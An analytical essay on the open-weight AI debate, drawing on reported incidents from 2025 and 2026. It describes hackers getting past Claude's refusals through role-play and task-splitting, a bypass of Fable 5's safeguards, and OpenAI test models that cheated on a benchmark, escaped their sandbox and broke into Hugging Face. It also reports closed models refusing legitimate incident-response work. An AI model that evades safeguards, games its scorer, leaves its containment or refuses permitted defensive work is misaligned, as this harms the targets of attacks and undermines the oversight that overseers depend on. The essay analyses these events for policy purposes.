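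There is more disagreement about how strict the check should be. In a statement quoted by Pandey, Hannah Swirsky, the charity's head of policy, said companies must "build tools which cannot be abused this way". Taken literally, this would rule out almost any capable image generator with public weights, because its developer can't stop people from retraining it privately. In the charity's polling, 82% of British adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. That figure doesn't measure how many would accept the end of open image models to achieve this.

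Opponents of such controls can point to the British offence as proof that a legislature can act against the abuse and leave open weights alone. The offence lets police charge a suspect who has an altered model on their computer, and it gives hosts a reason to remove such models. But Britain had already outlawed the images, and offenders kept making them. Both laws are hard to enforce against anonymous people working offline, because nobody sees what they do until an image or a model reaches someone else.

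Developers can also act earlier by filtering the training data. Thiel expected Stable Diffusion 2.0 to be safer than version 1.5 because its developers had filtered the data more strictly, and they still published the weights. The same reasoning applies to removing hacking material from a text model's training data. Restoring knowledge that a model never learned is harder than switching off its refusals. However, offenders can train a model further on the omitted material, and the 202 models on that one forum suggest that many are willing to. Filtering is probably more effective against casual misuse than against the organised communities that the Internet Watch Foundation studies, which can keep using the older models anyway.

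The narrow measures are worth having, but there isn't yet evidence that they are enough, and judging by the video figures, a check before release could help further. This argument applies to image and video generators, which produce the illegal material directly and can be tuned by offenders to depict a particular child. It is not a reason to withhold the weights of a language model that writes code or answers questions about the US Army.

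## Two incidents with Claude, a closed model: espionage in 2025 and withdrawal in 2026

The offenders who share altered image models mostly avoid hosted services, because the operator could trace them. In 2025 a group of hackers took that risk by using Claude, Anthropic's family of closed language models, for espionage, and Anthropic caught them. In June 2026 the American government forced the company to withdraw its two newest Claude models. People cited both incidents in the dispute over open weights, although neither involved an open-weight model.

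### The espionage campaign

The main source on the hacking is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025. Anthropic detected the hackers in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into what Anthropic called "a handful" of them.

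The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run programs and carry out long tasks on its own. They picked the targets and built the surrounding software, and Claude then did most of the hacking. It surveyed networks, looked for weak points, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers pretended to be security staff running defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked innocent.

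Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter summary, it estimated that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign, for instance to approve the move from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

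These figures measure effort rather than skill. A conventional network scanner also does nearly all the work of a scan. Claude mostly ran standard open-source programs for testing security, and people had already decided the operation's purpose. The new part seems to be that one model could run so many of these programs in sequence, against several targets at once, with so little supervision.

Claude also overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak speed of the attack in its summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

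### Murphy, LeCun and the missing evidence

On the day of publication, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote "Guys wake the f up" in a post that Common Dreams quoted, adding that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became "a national priority tomorrow." Scott Wiener, a California state senator, responded by defending a state law on large laboratories' safety practices.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture." The Stack reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into supporting regulation that would wipe out open-source models. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused the company of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory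 capture.

Anthropic did not propose any limits on open-weight models in its report. It advised security teams to try AI for defence and developers to share information about threats and keep investing in safeguards. Murphy's post didn't mention open models either, and the law Wiener defended was about the size of the developer. LeCun may have expected that any broad regulation would be harder on open models, whose developers have less control after release. That's a reasonable worry about what Congress might write, but it is not evidence that Anthropic wrote the report to bring about such regulation. A report about Chinese spies using Anthropic's own product would also be an odd way to promote closed models.

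The word "dubious" had more support. Security companies that describe an attack normally publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks. Anthropic published none. The security specialist djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" and complained that little of it could be verified. A consultant using the name Kostas T objected that the whole piece was about how useful Anthropic's AI was to intruders and didn't give defenders a single indicator. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes similar criticism from Kevin Beaumont, and quotes Daniel Card calling the report "a marketing stunt."

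Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, doubted the hacking itself. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can" when he got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. This objection is weaker, because Anthropic's account includes the hallucinations and the hackers had worked hard to get past the refusals.

The missing indicators are a bigger problem, because without them nobody outside the company could confirm the number of victims, the 80 to 90% figure or the attribution to China. Congress could not confirm these claims either, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) took its description of the operation from Anthropic's report when it invited the company to testify at a hearing on December 17.

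Later evidence at least makes the automation believable. In June 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) summarised an investigation by OALABS Research into a single hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. The hacker used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The investigators had a copy of the hacker's working files, so they didn't depend on either company's word. They found that vague, unskilled requests were often enough and that Claude filled in the rest. This makes Tentler's general disbelief hard to maintain, though it doesn't confirm Chinese involvement in the 2025 campaign.

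### Failed safeguards, successful monitoring

An attack through a closed service could be used to argue for or against open weights. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards while Anthropic was monitoring the service, so one could conclude that closing a model achieves little. The marginal risk of publishing weights would then be smaller.

The OALABS case supports this. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request more mildly, insisted the work was authorised, and got the help. Uren points out that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking can look identical unless one knows what the user intends, but doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless.

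Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* draws the opposite lesson from the Chinese campaign. It argues that Anthropic discovered and stopped the hackers "only" because they had used a proprietary model, and that as open models such as DeepSeek's improve, attackers will switch to them and operate with little or no oversight.

Anthropic's own account supports the claim that monitoring helped. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and over the next ten days the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It then improved its detection. But some intrusions had succeeded by then, and Anthropic saw signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams. Banning an account doesn't remove an intruder already inside a victim's network. Anthropic also didn't disclose how long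 the hackers had been at work before it noticed them.

"Only" is probably too strong, too, because defenders can sometimes recognise AI-assisted hacking from the outside, whichever model the hackers use. A month before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity concluded that a different group, which it believed to be linked to China, was using language models. Volexity inferred this without a developer's records, from attacks that were fast and varied and included some nonsensical decisions. According to The Stack, it also published the kind of technical details that Anthropic left out.

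Anthropic could look up the same customer's other targets, which a firm like Volexity can't do, and warn organisations that had no idea anyone was attacking them. This was perhaps the greatest advantage of the closed service. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have had a list of their targets.

Claude's safeguards failed, and Anthropic's monitoring caught the hackers, but late. How much this bears on open weights depends on whether the hackers could have done as well with an open model in September 2025. The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic. AI Risk Explorer, in *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, offers two possible answers. This campaign may have been one of many, with others relying on Chinese or open-weight models, whose use Anthropic can't see.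 Or American models may have been more capable, and the hackers thought them worth the risk of detection.

If the hackers chose Claude because it was better, then the open models of 2025 added little to what this group could already do. With image generators, by contrast, offenders preferred the downloadable model. But the hackers would prefer closed models only as long as those models kept a useful lead. By June 2026 Uren thought that the hacker in the OALABS case could easily have achieved the same automation with Qwen 3.6, an open model that users can run on their own machines. Uren didn't report testing this, but if Uren is right, hackers of that kind can now use a capable model that nobody is monitoring.

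This is a serious argument for caution about future releases, but it is a forecast, and the Chinese campaign can support only the part about monitoring. Determining whether criminals have moved to open models would require evidence from attacks that used those models.

Anthropic asked why it should release models that hackers can misuse on this scale. It answered that defenders need the same abilities, and that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from this attack. The developer of an open-weight model could make much the same argument. Anthropic's version relied on Claude's strong safeguards, although the hackers had got past them.

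### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing. This is Anthropic's trusted access programme, which gives vetted security workers a closed model that refuses less.

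On June 12 the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order followed a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws and show how to exploit one.

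In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered even its foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality on the spot, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to The Decoder, the government had given it 90 minutes to comply, and the models were offline by 10 p.m. that day.

The two sides disagree about what happened earlier that day. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Both accounts may be partly true, since Anthropic plainly didn't want to take the model down and thought the finding was minor.

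Its tests support that view of the finding. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who called the government's response wildly disproportionate, had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. But people with less at stake in the company reached much the same conclusion.

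### Stamos's argument from substitutes

The most prominent of them was Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at an AI security startup. He organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. When SC Media covered it, 126 people from the security industry had signed. They called models of the Mythos class "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good," and said that other models, including Kimi 2.7, could do what Amazon had got Fable to do.

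Stamos qualified this claim in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He said Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding flaws, able to search a huge body of code for hours and then write complete working attacks. Amazon hadn't claimed to get anything like that from Fable. Stamos expected downloadable Chinese models to be far past Mythos within a year, but he didn't say they had already caught up.

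This argument applies the idea of marginal risk to a closed model. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that is free to download, taking Fable away doesn't stop the attacker, and security teams lose a tool. The argument works well for the abilities in Amazon's report but not for Mythos, which the order also covered. By Stamos's own account, attackers had no equal substitute for Mythos in June 2026.

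Some critics thought the signatories were inconsistent, including Zack Korman, who co-founded another AI security startup and said that their statements "contradict each other." The signatories argued that the models weren't unique, but they also complained, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders." Both claims can be true if Fable was better at other defensive work than at the tasks in Amazon's report, and Stamos did say that it had looked very good for automating defence. Korman also pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos in the first place.

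A better argument for the order is that Fable and Mythos share a model, so a much broader bypass could give Fable's public users the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted ones. Anthropic said that nobody had found such a bypass, but admitted that someone probably would eventually. A government could reasonably see a small bypass as a warning. Still, there is no public sign that officials had evidence of a broader one, and Anthropic said that the officials' letter gave no specifics.

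In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department on June 18 for its reasons. They also asked whether other public models, "including open weight models, that remain unrestricted," had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all models against one standard.

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop all new releases by the leading laboratories. Such a rule would be even harder on open-weight models, because every capable one would fail it on the day of its release. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that users can easily remove the separate programs that screen requests, and cites research showing that someone with the weights can always get past the refusals trained into the model. A government that wanted to treat open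 and closed models alike would have to assess what each can do without its safeguards.

Stamos suggested something similar, with written rules and enforcement only against models that can create complete, usable attacks. But he doubted that regulating the core models would be useful in the end, because the open ones would escape it. He would start with consumer products such as "nudify" apps and addictive chatbots, where he thought most of the harm was happening.

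The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after nearly three weeks, with a new filter that Anthropic said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic promised the government more access to new models before release. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how severe a bypass is. The draft's first criterion is how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. Amazon's finding would have scored very low on that criterion, since Kimi K2.7 was already available to anyone.

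### Models nobody can switch off

By then, supporters of open weights had a new argument. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who used to lead Google Brain, thought the controls were inappropriate and expected them to push companies and governments towards AI that nobody else could shut off, including open-source models. He blamed both the US government and Anthropic, which had restricted the use of Fable to develop competing language models and had at first secretly weakened Fable's answers to people doing such work. Ng accepted limits on hacking and biological weapons, so he was objecting to control over access rather than to safeguards in general.

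Stamos cited Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who advised companies to keep at least a backup open-weight model because they could no longer rely on American providers for anything critical. LeCun, who had left Meta and founded a company committed to open source, compared the order to a ban on the printing press and called closed models a fundamental flaw (TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026)). He had accused Anthropic of scaremongering in November, as had Sacks at some point, but LeCun now defended the public's access to its models while Sacks defended an order that treated one of them as a danger.

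Some customers reacted as Ng expected. Developers and executives told The Information that building on closed models such as Fable 5 had hurt them and that they were increasingly interested in open ones. Cost was another reason. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, was experimenting with GLM 5.2 and Kimi 2.7 to keep its AI spending flat, and might have done so even if Fable had stayed online.

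The practical damage was also smaller than it could have been. Fable had been public for only three days, which Stamos thought was too short for companies to have built it into anything essential. He was more worried about older models such as Opus 4.8, and expected serious failures around the world if the government pulled one. Most companies had no automatic way to switch to another supplier and hadn't tested how their systems would behave if they did. A company that downloads an open-weight model as a backup still has to make these preparations.

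Open weights also offer less independence than the slogan suggests. Stamos acknowledged that GLM 5.2 is too large for normal home hardware and expected people to run it through hosting providers. A provider can obey a government order as quickly as Anthropic did. A customer could then move the model to another provider, perhaps abroad, which no Fable customer could do, but this takes time and money. A firm that owns enough hardware to run the model is much safer from a sudden shutdown.

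The use of open models is still subject to the law. Kahn notes that the most capable ones are Chinese, and that Washington might forbid American firms to use them. The Information considered such a ban hard to enforce except against companies that do business with the government, though a bank would probably obey it anyway. A European company's main worry is instead that an American official will cut off an American service, and a copy of the weights on its own servers protects it well against that.

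Published weights can't be recalled, which protects customers from withdrawals but also worries supporters of restriction. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, customers would have been spared a pointless interruption, because Amazon's finding was minor. But if Amazon had found a reliable way to produce complete attacks, the ability to withdraw the model within hours would have been extremely valuable. The June episode is evidence that a government can use this power badly, but one bad use doesn't show that the power is worthless.

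### One premise, two conclusions

People who drew opposite lessons from the two incidents all expected open models to keep getting closer to the leading closed ones. From this, Just Security inferred that hackers would soon escape the kind of monitoring that caught the Chinese group. Stamos and Uren inferred that restricting a closed model is futile, because its abilities will soon be available to everyone. Both inferences can be correct, and together they imply that the benefits of closed models will shrink. That is bad news, but it doesn't determine what to do about open models.

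That depends on whether anyone can slow the release of capable weights. Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would focus on better security for governments and companies. Just Security also supports stronger defences, but hopes that China will require safeguards on its models in parallel with the United States. If only the United States restricted releases, Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of GLM 5.2, could still publish their weights. The restriction might even worsen the problem that customers complained about in June, since they would have fewer alternatives to American closed services and no American open models.

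The incidents also involved very different uses of control over a closed model. In 2025 Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the hackers, without affecting its other customers. In 2026 every user lost access to two models under a government order based on one finding about one of them. A developer that publishes its weights gives up the ability to cut off particular users or withdraw the model from everyone. Customers who fear another withdrawal have a good reason to want open weights, but better rules could also address much of that fear. Anthropic and Stamos both asked for a transparent legal process with published standards, so that a developer would know why the government was blocking its model and what it had to fix. Rules could not, however, give the developer of an open-weight model records like those Anthropic used to identify the thirty targets.

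## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on a standard benchmark of hacking ability, with their refusals reduced for the evaluation. While trying to cheat on the benchmark, the models left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI failed for days to notice that its own models were attacking another company, whereas Anthropic had caught the hackers of 2025 because they were using its service and it could see what they did.

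Hugging Face announced the break-in on the day Moonshot launched Kimi K3, as The Stack noted, and the incident was bound to become part of the dispute over open weights. But for five days the public didn't know what kind of model was responsible.

### The timeline

- July 9 to 13: Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from these days, according to its own account, extracted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The models worked through other companies' services at first and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.
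- July 16: In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company announced that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with the public models on its site.
- July 21: OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which had become widely available on July 9, and mentioned a more capable model that it had not released.
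- July 27: Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline.
- July 28: OpenAI added that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that it had deactivated the prototype. The models had also got into one account on each of four other services.
- July 29: OpenAI said that the security firm CrowdStrike was checking its account of events. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, would assess the models' behaviour.

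OpenAI's technical report and the outside assessment followed on August 26.

### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it didn't know whether the attacker had used "a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one." A jailbroken model is one whose safeguards a user has bypassed. The attack actually came from a closed model whose own developer had deliberately reduced its refusals, a possibility Hugging Face had not listed.

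The Stack and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) both reported that the model was unknown. Some readers were less careful, and one commenter under Hugging Face's announcement wondered how the attackers were doing this "with open weights/system prompt modifications."

The more common mistake was to assume a human attacker, when nobody had meant to attack Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quoted Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails." Delangue also believed his team had caught the attack before "the initiating humans" became involved.

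Supporters of open weights used the incident more than their opponents did in those five days, because Hugging Face had investigated it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after closed models refused to help. David Sacks cited the case to argue that American guardrails had hurt defenders. He also accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition," according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). OpenAI's admission didn't undermine his point about guardrails, because that point didn't depend on what the attacker had used.

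Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expressed the opposite worry on July 20, when he warned that the gap between "the controllable frontier" and the "lawless openly diffused frontier" was shrinking (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). He was writing about test results and didn't mention the attack. The next day, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, which fall on the "controllable" side of Clark's distinction, had been out of its control the week before.

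Hugging Face may have had a better idea of who attacked it than its announcement suggested. Klonick writes in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the company suspected a leading laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated. Tom's Hardware reported that Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, later said the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. This behavior was a good clue to the motive, but it couldn't show whether the model's weights were public.

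Delangue's conclusion hardly changed once the source of the attack was known, because his case for giving defenders access rested on what had happened during the investigation. On July 20 he had argued that defenders needed open models because attackers had no restraints. He now said the incident proved that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret," and again called for broad access for defenders (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

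Two other responses focused on OpenAI and were not about publishing weights. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that society should take loss of control seriously.

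Two academics in the same article did discuss open models. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said American policy should support open models that could compete with Chinese ones, so that defenders wouldn't have to rely on China's. Robert Trager of Oxford thought governments were more likely to restrict open models. He said that "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them", and that governments would then have to do more to protect organisations from attack.

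### How OpenAI was identified

OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's models. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI began an internal investigation after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the models had stored elsewhere, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

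The incident is mixed evidence for the claim that closed models make attacks easier to trace. OpenAI's records of what its models had done helped to trace the attack within a day or so of someone looking. But nobody looked for a week, and the decisive step was a comparison with ordinary traces on Hugging Face's side. If a criminal had run an open-weight model privately, Hugging Face would have had only those traces.

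If OpenAI hadn't noticed, the event might still be recorded as an attack by an unknown model. Supporters and opponents of open weights could each have kept assuming that the model was one that supported their argument.

### A warning of what open models will do

After OpenAI's admission, people who worry about open weights had to use an attack by a closed model to argue about open ones. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that many saw the attack as a sign of worse ones to come once open models catch up.

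OpenAI had turned safeguards off when its models broke into Hugging Face. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) argued that people will soon be able to download models that can do the same, because open-weight models are only months behind and their users can easily remove the safeguards. "Thanks to OpenAI's sloppy testing sandbox, we've seen what that'll look like," he wrote. He still opposed an outright American ban on foreign open-weight models, partly because they had just proved useful to Hugging Face.

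OpenAI similarly predicted in its technical report that criminals would deliberately use groups of AI agents like the one in this incident. It did not ask for limits on open weights, and in July it had signed an industry letter against banning them.

The estimate of the lag comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI matched each open model to the closed model most similar to it in hacking ability, then counted the months between their release dates.

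The first of two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

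The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model released just under seven months earlier. From both tests, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from 2025.

The range fits the best open model better than open models in general. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

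A bigger problem is that the lag only shows how long ago closed models could do what open models can do now. Uren wrote that AISI had compared the Chinese models with GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, but the four-to-seven-month figure comes entirely from matches with older models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

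GPT-5.6 Sol became widely available on July 9, 2026, so if the lag holds anyway, an equally capable open model should appear between November 2026 and February 2027. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the incident, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The prototype did most of the rest. It has no release date to count from, so AISI's method can't be used to predict when an open model will match it.

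*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 23, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so about half the time.

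The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 solved some long hacking tasks from a set on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved tasks from this set in early 2026, and they kept a clear lead in sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks, the abilities that mattered most in the July break-in.

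The break-in also required many copies of the models working together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 copies, running as separate agents, found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate. Someone who downloads an equally skilled open model would have to pay to run many copies for days, and those copies might not work together as well.

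Some differences would make the attacker's job easier, though. A criminal can tell the model to attack, and can choose a victim with weaker defences than Hugging Face.

The safeguards part of the argument holds up well. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro rarely refused AISI's tasks, and when V4-Pro did, the testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public service would have detected the July activity as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and its agreement with METR did not cover the question. Even so, a user running a downloaded model wouldn't have those safeguards.

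The incident adds evidence that this ability works outside the simulated tests. The models got into Hugging Face despite its staff and monitoring, whereas AISI's test networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. That makes the forecast about open models more credible, although its date remains very uncertain.

It also makes the lag important for policy, because NTIA wanted the government to act during that time. Four to seven months is long enough to repair software and warn companies, but it is a very short time to pass a law.

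### A failure inside a closed laboratory

Other critics focused on OpenAI's conduct. Klonick, a law professor, argued that OpenAI had described a failure of its controls as proof of its models' power, and that Congress might therefore regulate the wrong thing. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." On this view, a rule about publishing weights would not address the problem, because OpenAI hadn't published the weights of either model.

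OpenAI's technical report largely bears this out, and is more believable on this point because the facts embarrass OpenAI. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the hacking benchmark and decided they didn't need to stop the test. After another alert on July 5, they found a serious break-in by the models within OpenAI's own research systems. They blocked the route the models had used and resumed the tests on July 7. On July 8 the models reached the internet by another route.

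There may have been earlier warnings too. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced a New York Times summary saying that two employees, who spoke anonymously, had told top executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring models properly during tests. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could come out on time.

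METR's assessment identifies another cause, unrelated to security. Some of the benchmark's tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. The agents found the answers within hours but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

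METR's three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, though METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed alerts is still OpenAI's own.

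The models' ability and OpenAI's carelessness both contributed to the escape. Klonick wrote a month before these reports that the models escaped "because someone left the door open," which is a bit too simple. The models found flaws in outside software that its maker didn't know about, and found another after OpenAI had blocked the first route. A more careful company might also have missed these flaws. But OpenAI knew by July 5 that its models could break out of their limits, and it restarted the tests two days later.

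The complaint about disclosure is weaker than the one about containment. OpenAI said in its first statement, on July 21, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That sounds better than it was, because the alert came six days after the intrusion had ended and concerned OpenAI's own systems. But the delay was long because OpenAI hadn't made the connection, and it went public the day after it did. It can still fairly be blamed for leaving the June and early July alerts out of that statement.

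A rule on open weights would not have prevented any of this. Peter Wallich, a former AISI policy expert, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Outside audits, standards for containing dangerous tests, and perhaps a duty to report incidents such as the one on July 5 might have helped.

But this doesn't answer Uren's argument, which is about what other people will do with later models after release. Keeping the weights private also had some value in this case. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype, and it locked the copies away, which it could not have done with a published model.

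The incident also complicates mandatory pre-release testing, the restriction that best fits Uren's warning. To find out what an open-weight model can do once users have removed its refusals, testers have to run it without them, much as OpenAI did in July. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at Berkeley, asking how risky such tests are if laboratories can't set them up any other way. A law that required these tests for every powerful model would also have to set rules for containing the tests.

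## How Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the attack

Supporters of open weights took Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 as evidence that restrictions would hurt defenders. The strength of that evidence depends on what the model did in the investigation and whether a closed model could have done the same.

### From the alarm to the timeline

Hugging Face had detected the attack with a different system. It was already using language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face did not name those models in its July 16 disclosure, so they could have been open or closed.

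The staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. They first sent the material to leading closed models through the developers' commercial services. The services blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, working exploits and traces of the channel the intruder had used to control machines. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

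Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure which models had refused. It later named Claude Opus and Fable in a technical report, quoted in PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, and said that they had refused "a large part of that work."

Anthropic had expected some refusals of this kind. When it announced Fable 5's return on June 30, it said, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that it had set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. A request had to look "very clearly safe" to get through, and a file of real exploits doesn't. Anthropic had added a stricter filter to get Fable back online after the government's order in June, so that order may be partly responsible for Hugging Face's trouble.

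Safeguards of this kind can hinder an investigator more than a criminal. The hacker in the OALABS case got past refusals by rewording each request more mildly. An investigator is less able to do that, because they have to give the model the evidence unaltered.

Hugging Face then ran the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents went through the whole log, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They also extracted indicators of compromise, the technical traces that critics had wanted from Anthropic in 2025. The intruder had split much of its code into pieces and encrypted it. Hugging Face says in its later report, excerpted on Schneier on Security, that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, deciphered most of this code. The final reconstruction grouped the intruder's actions into about 6,280 clusters.

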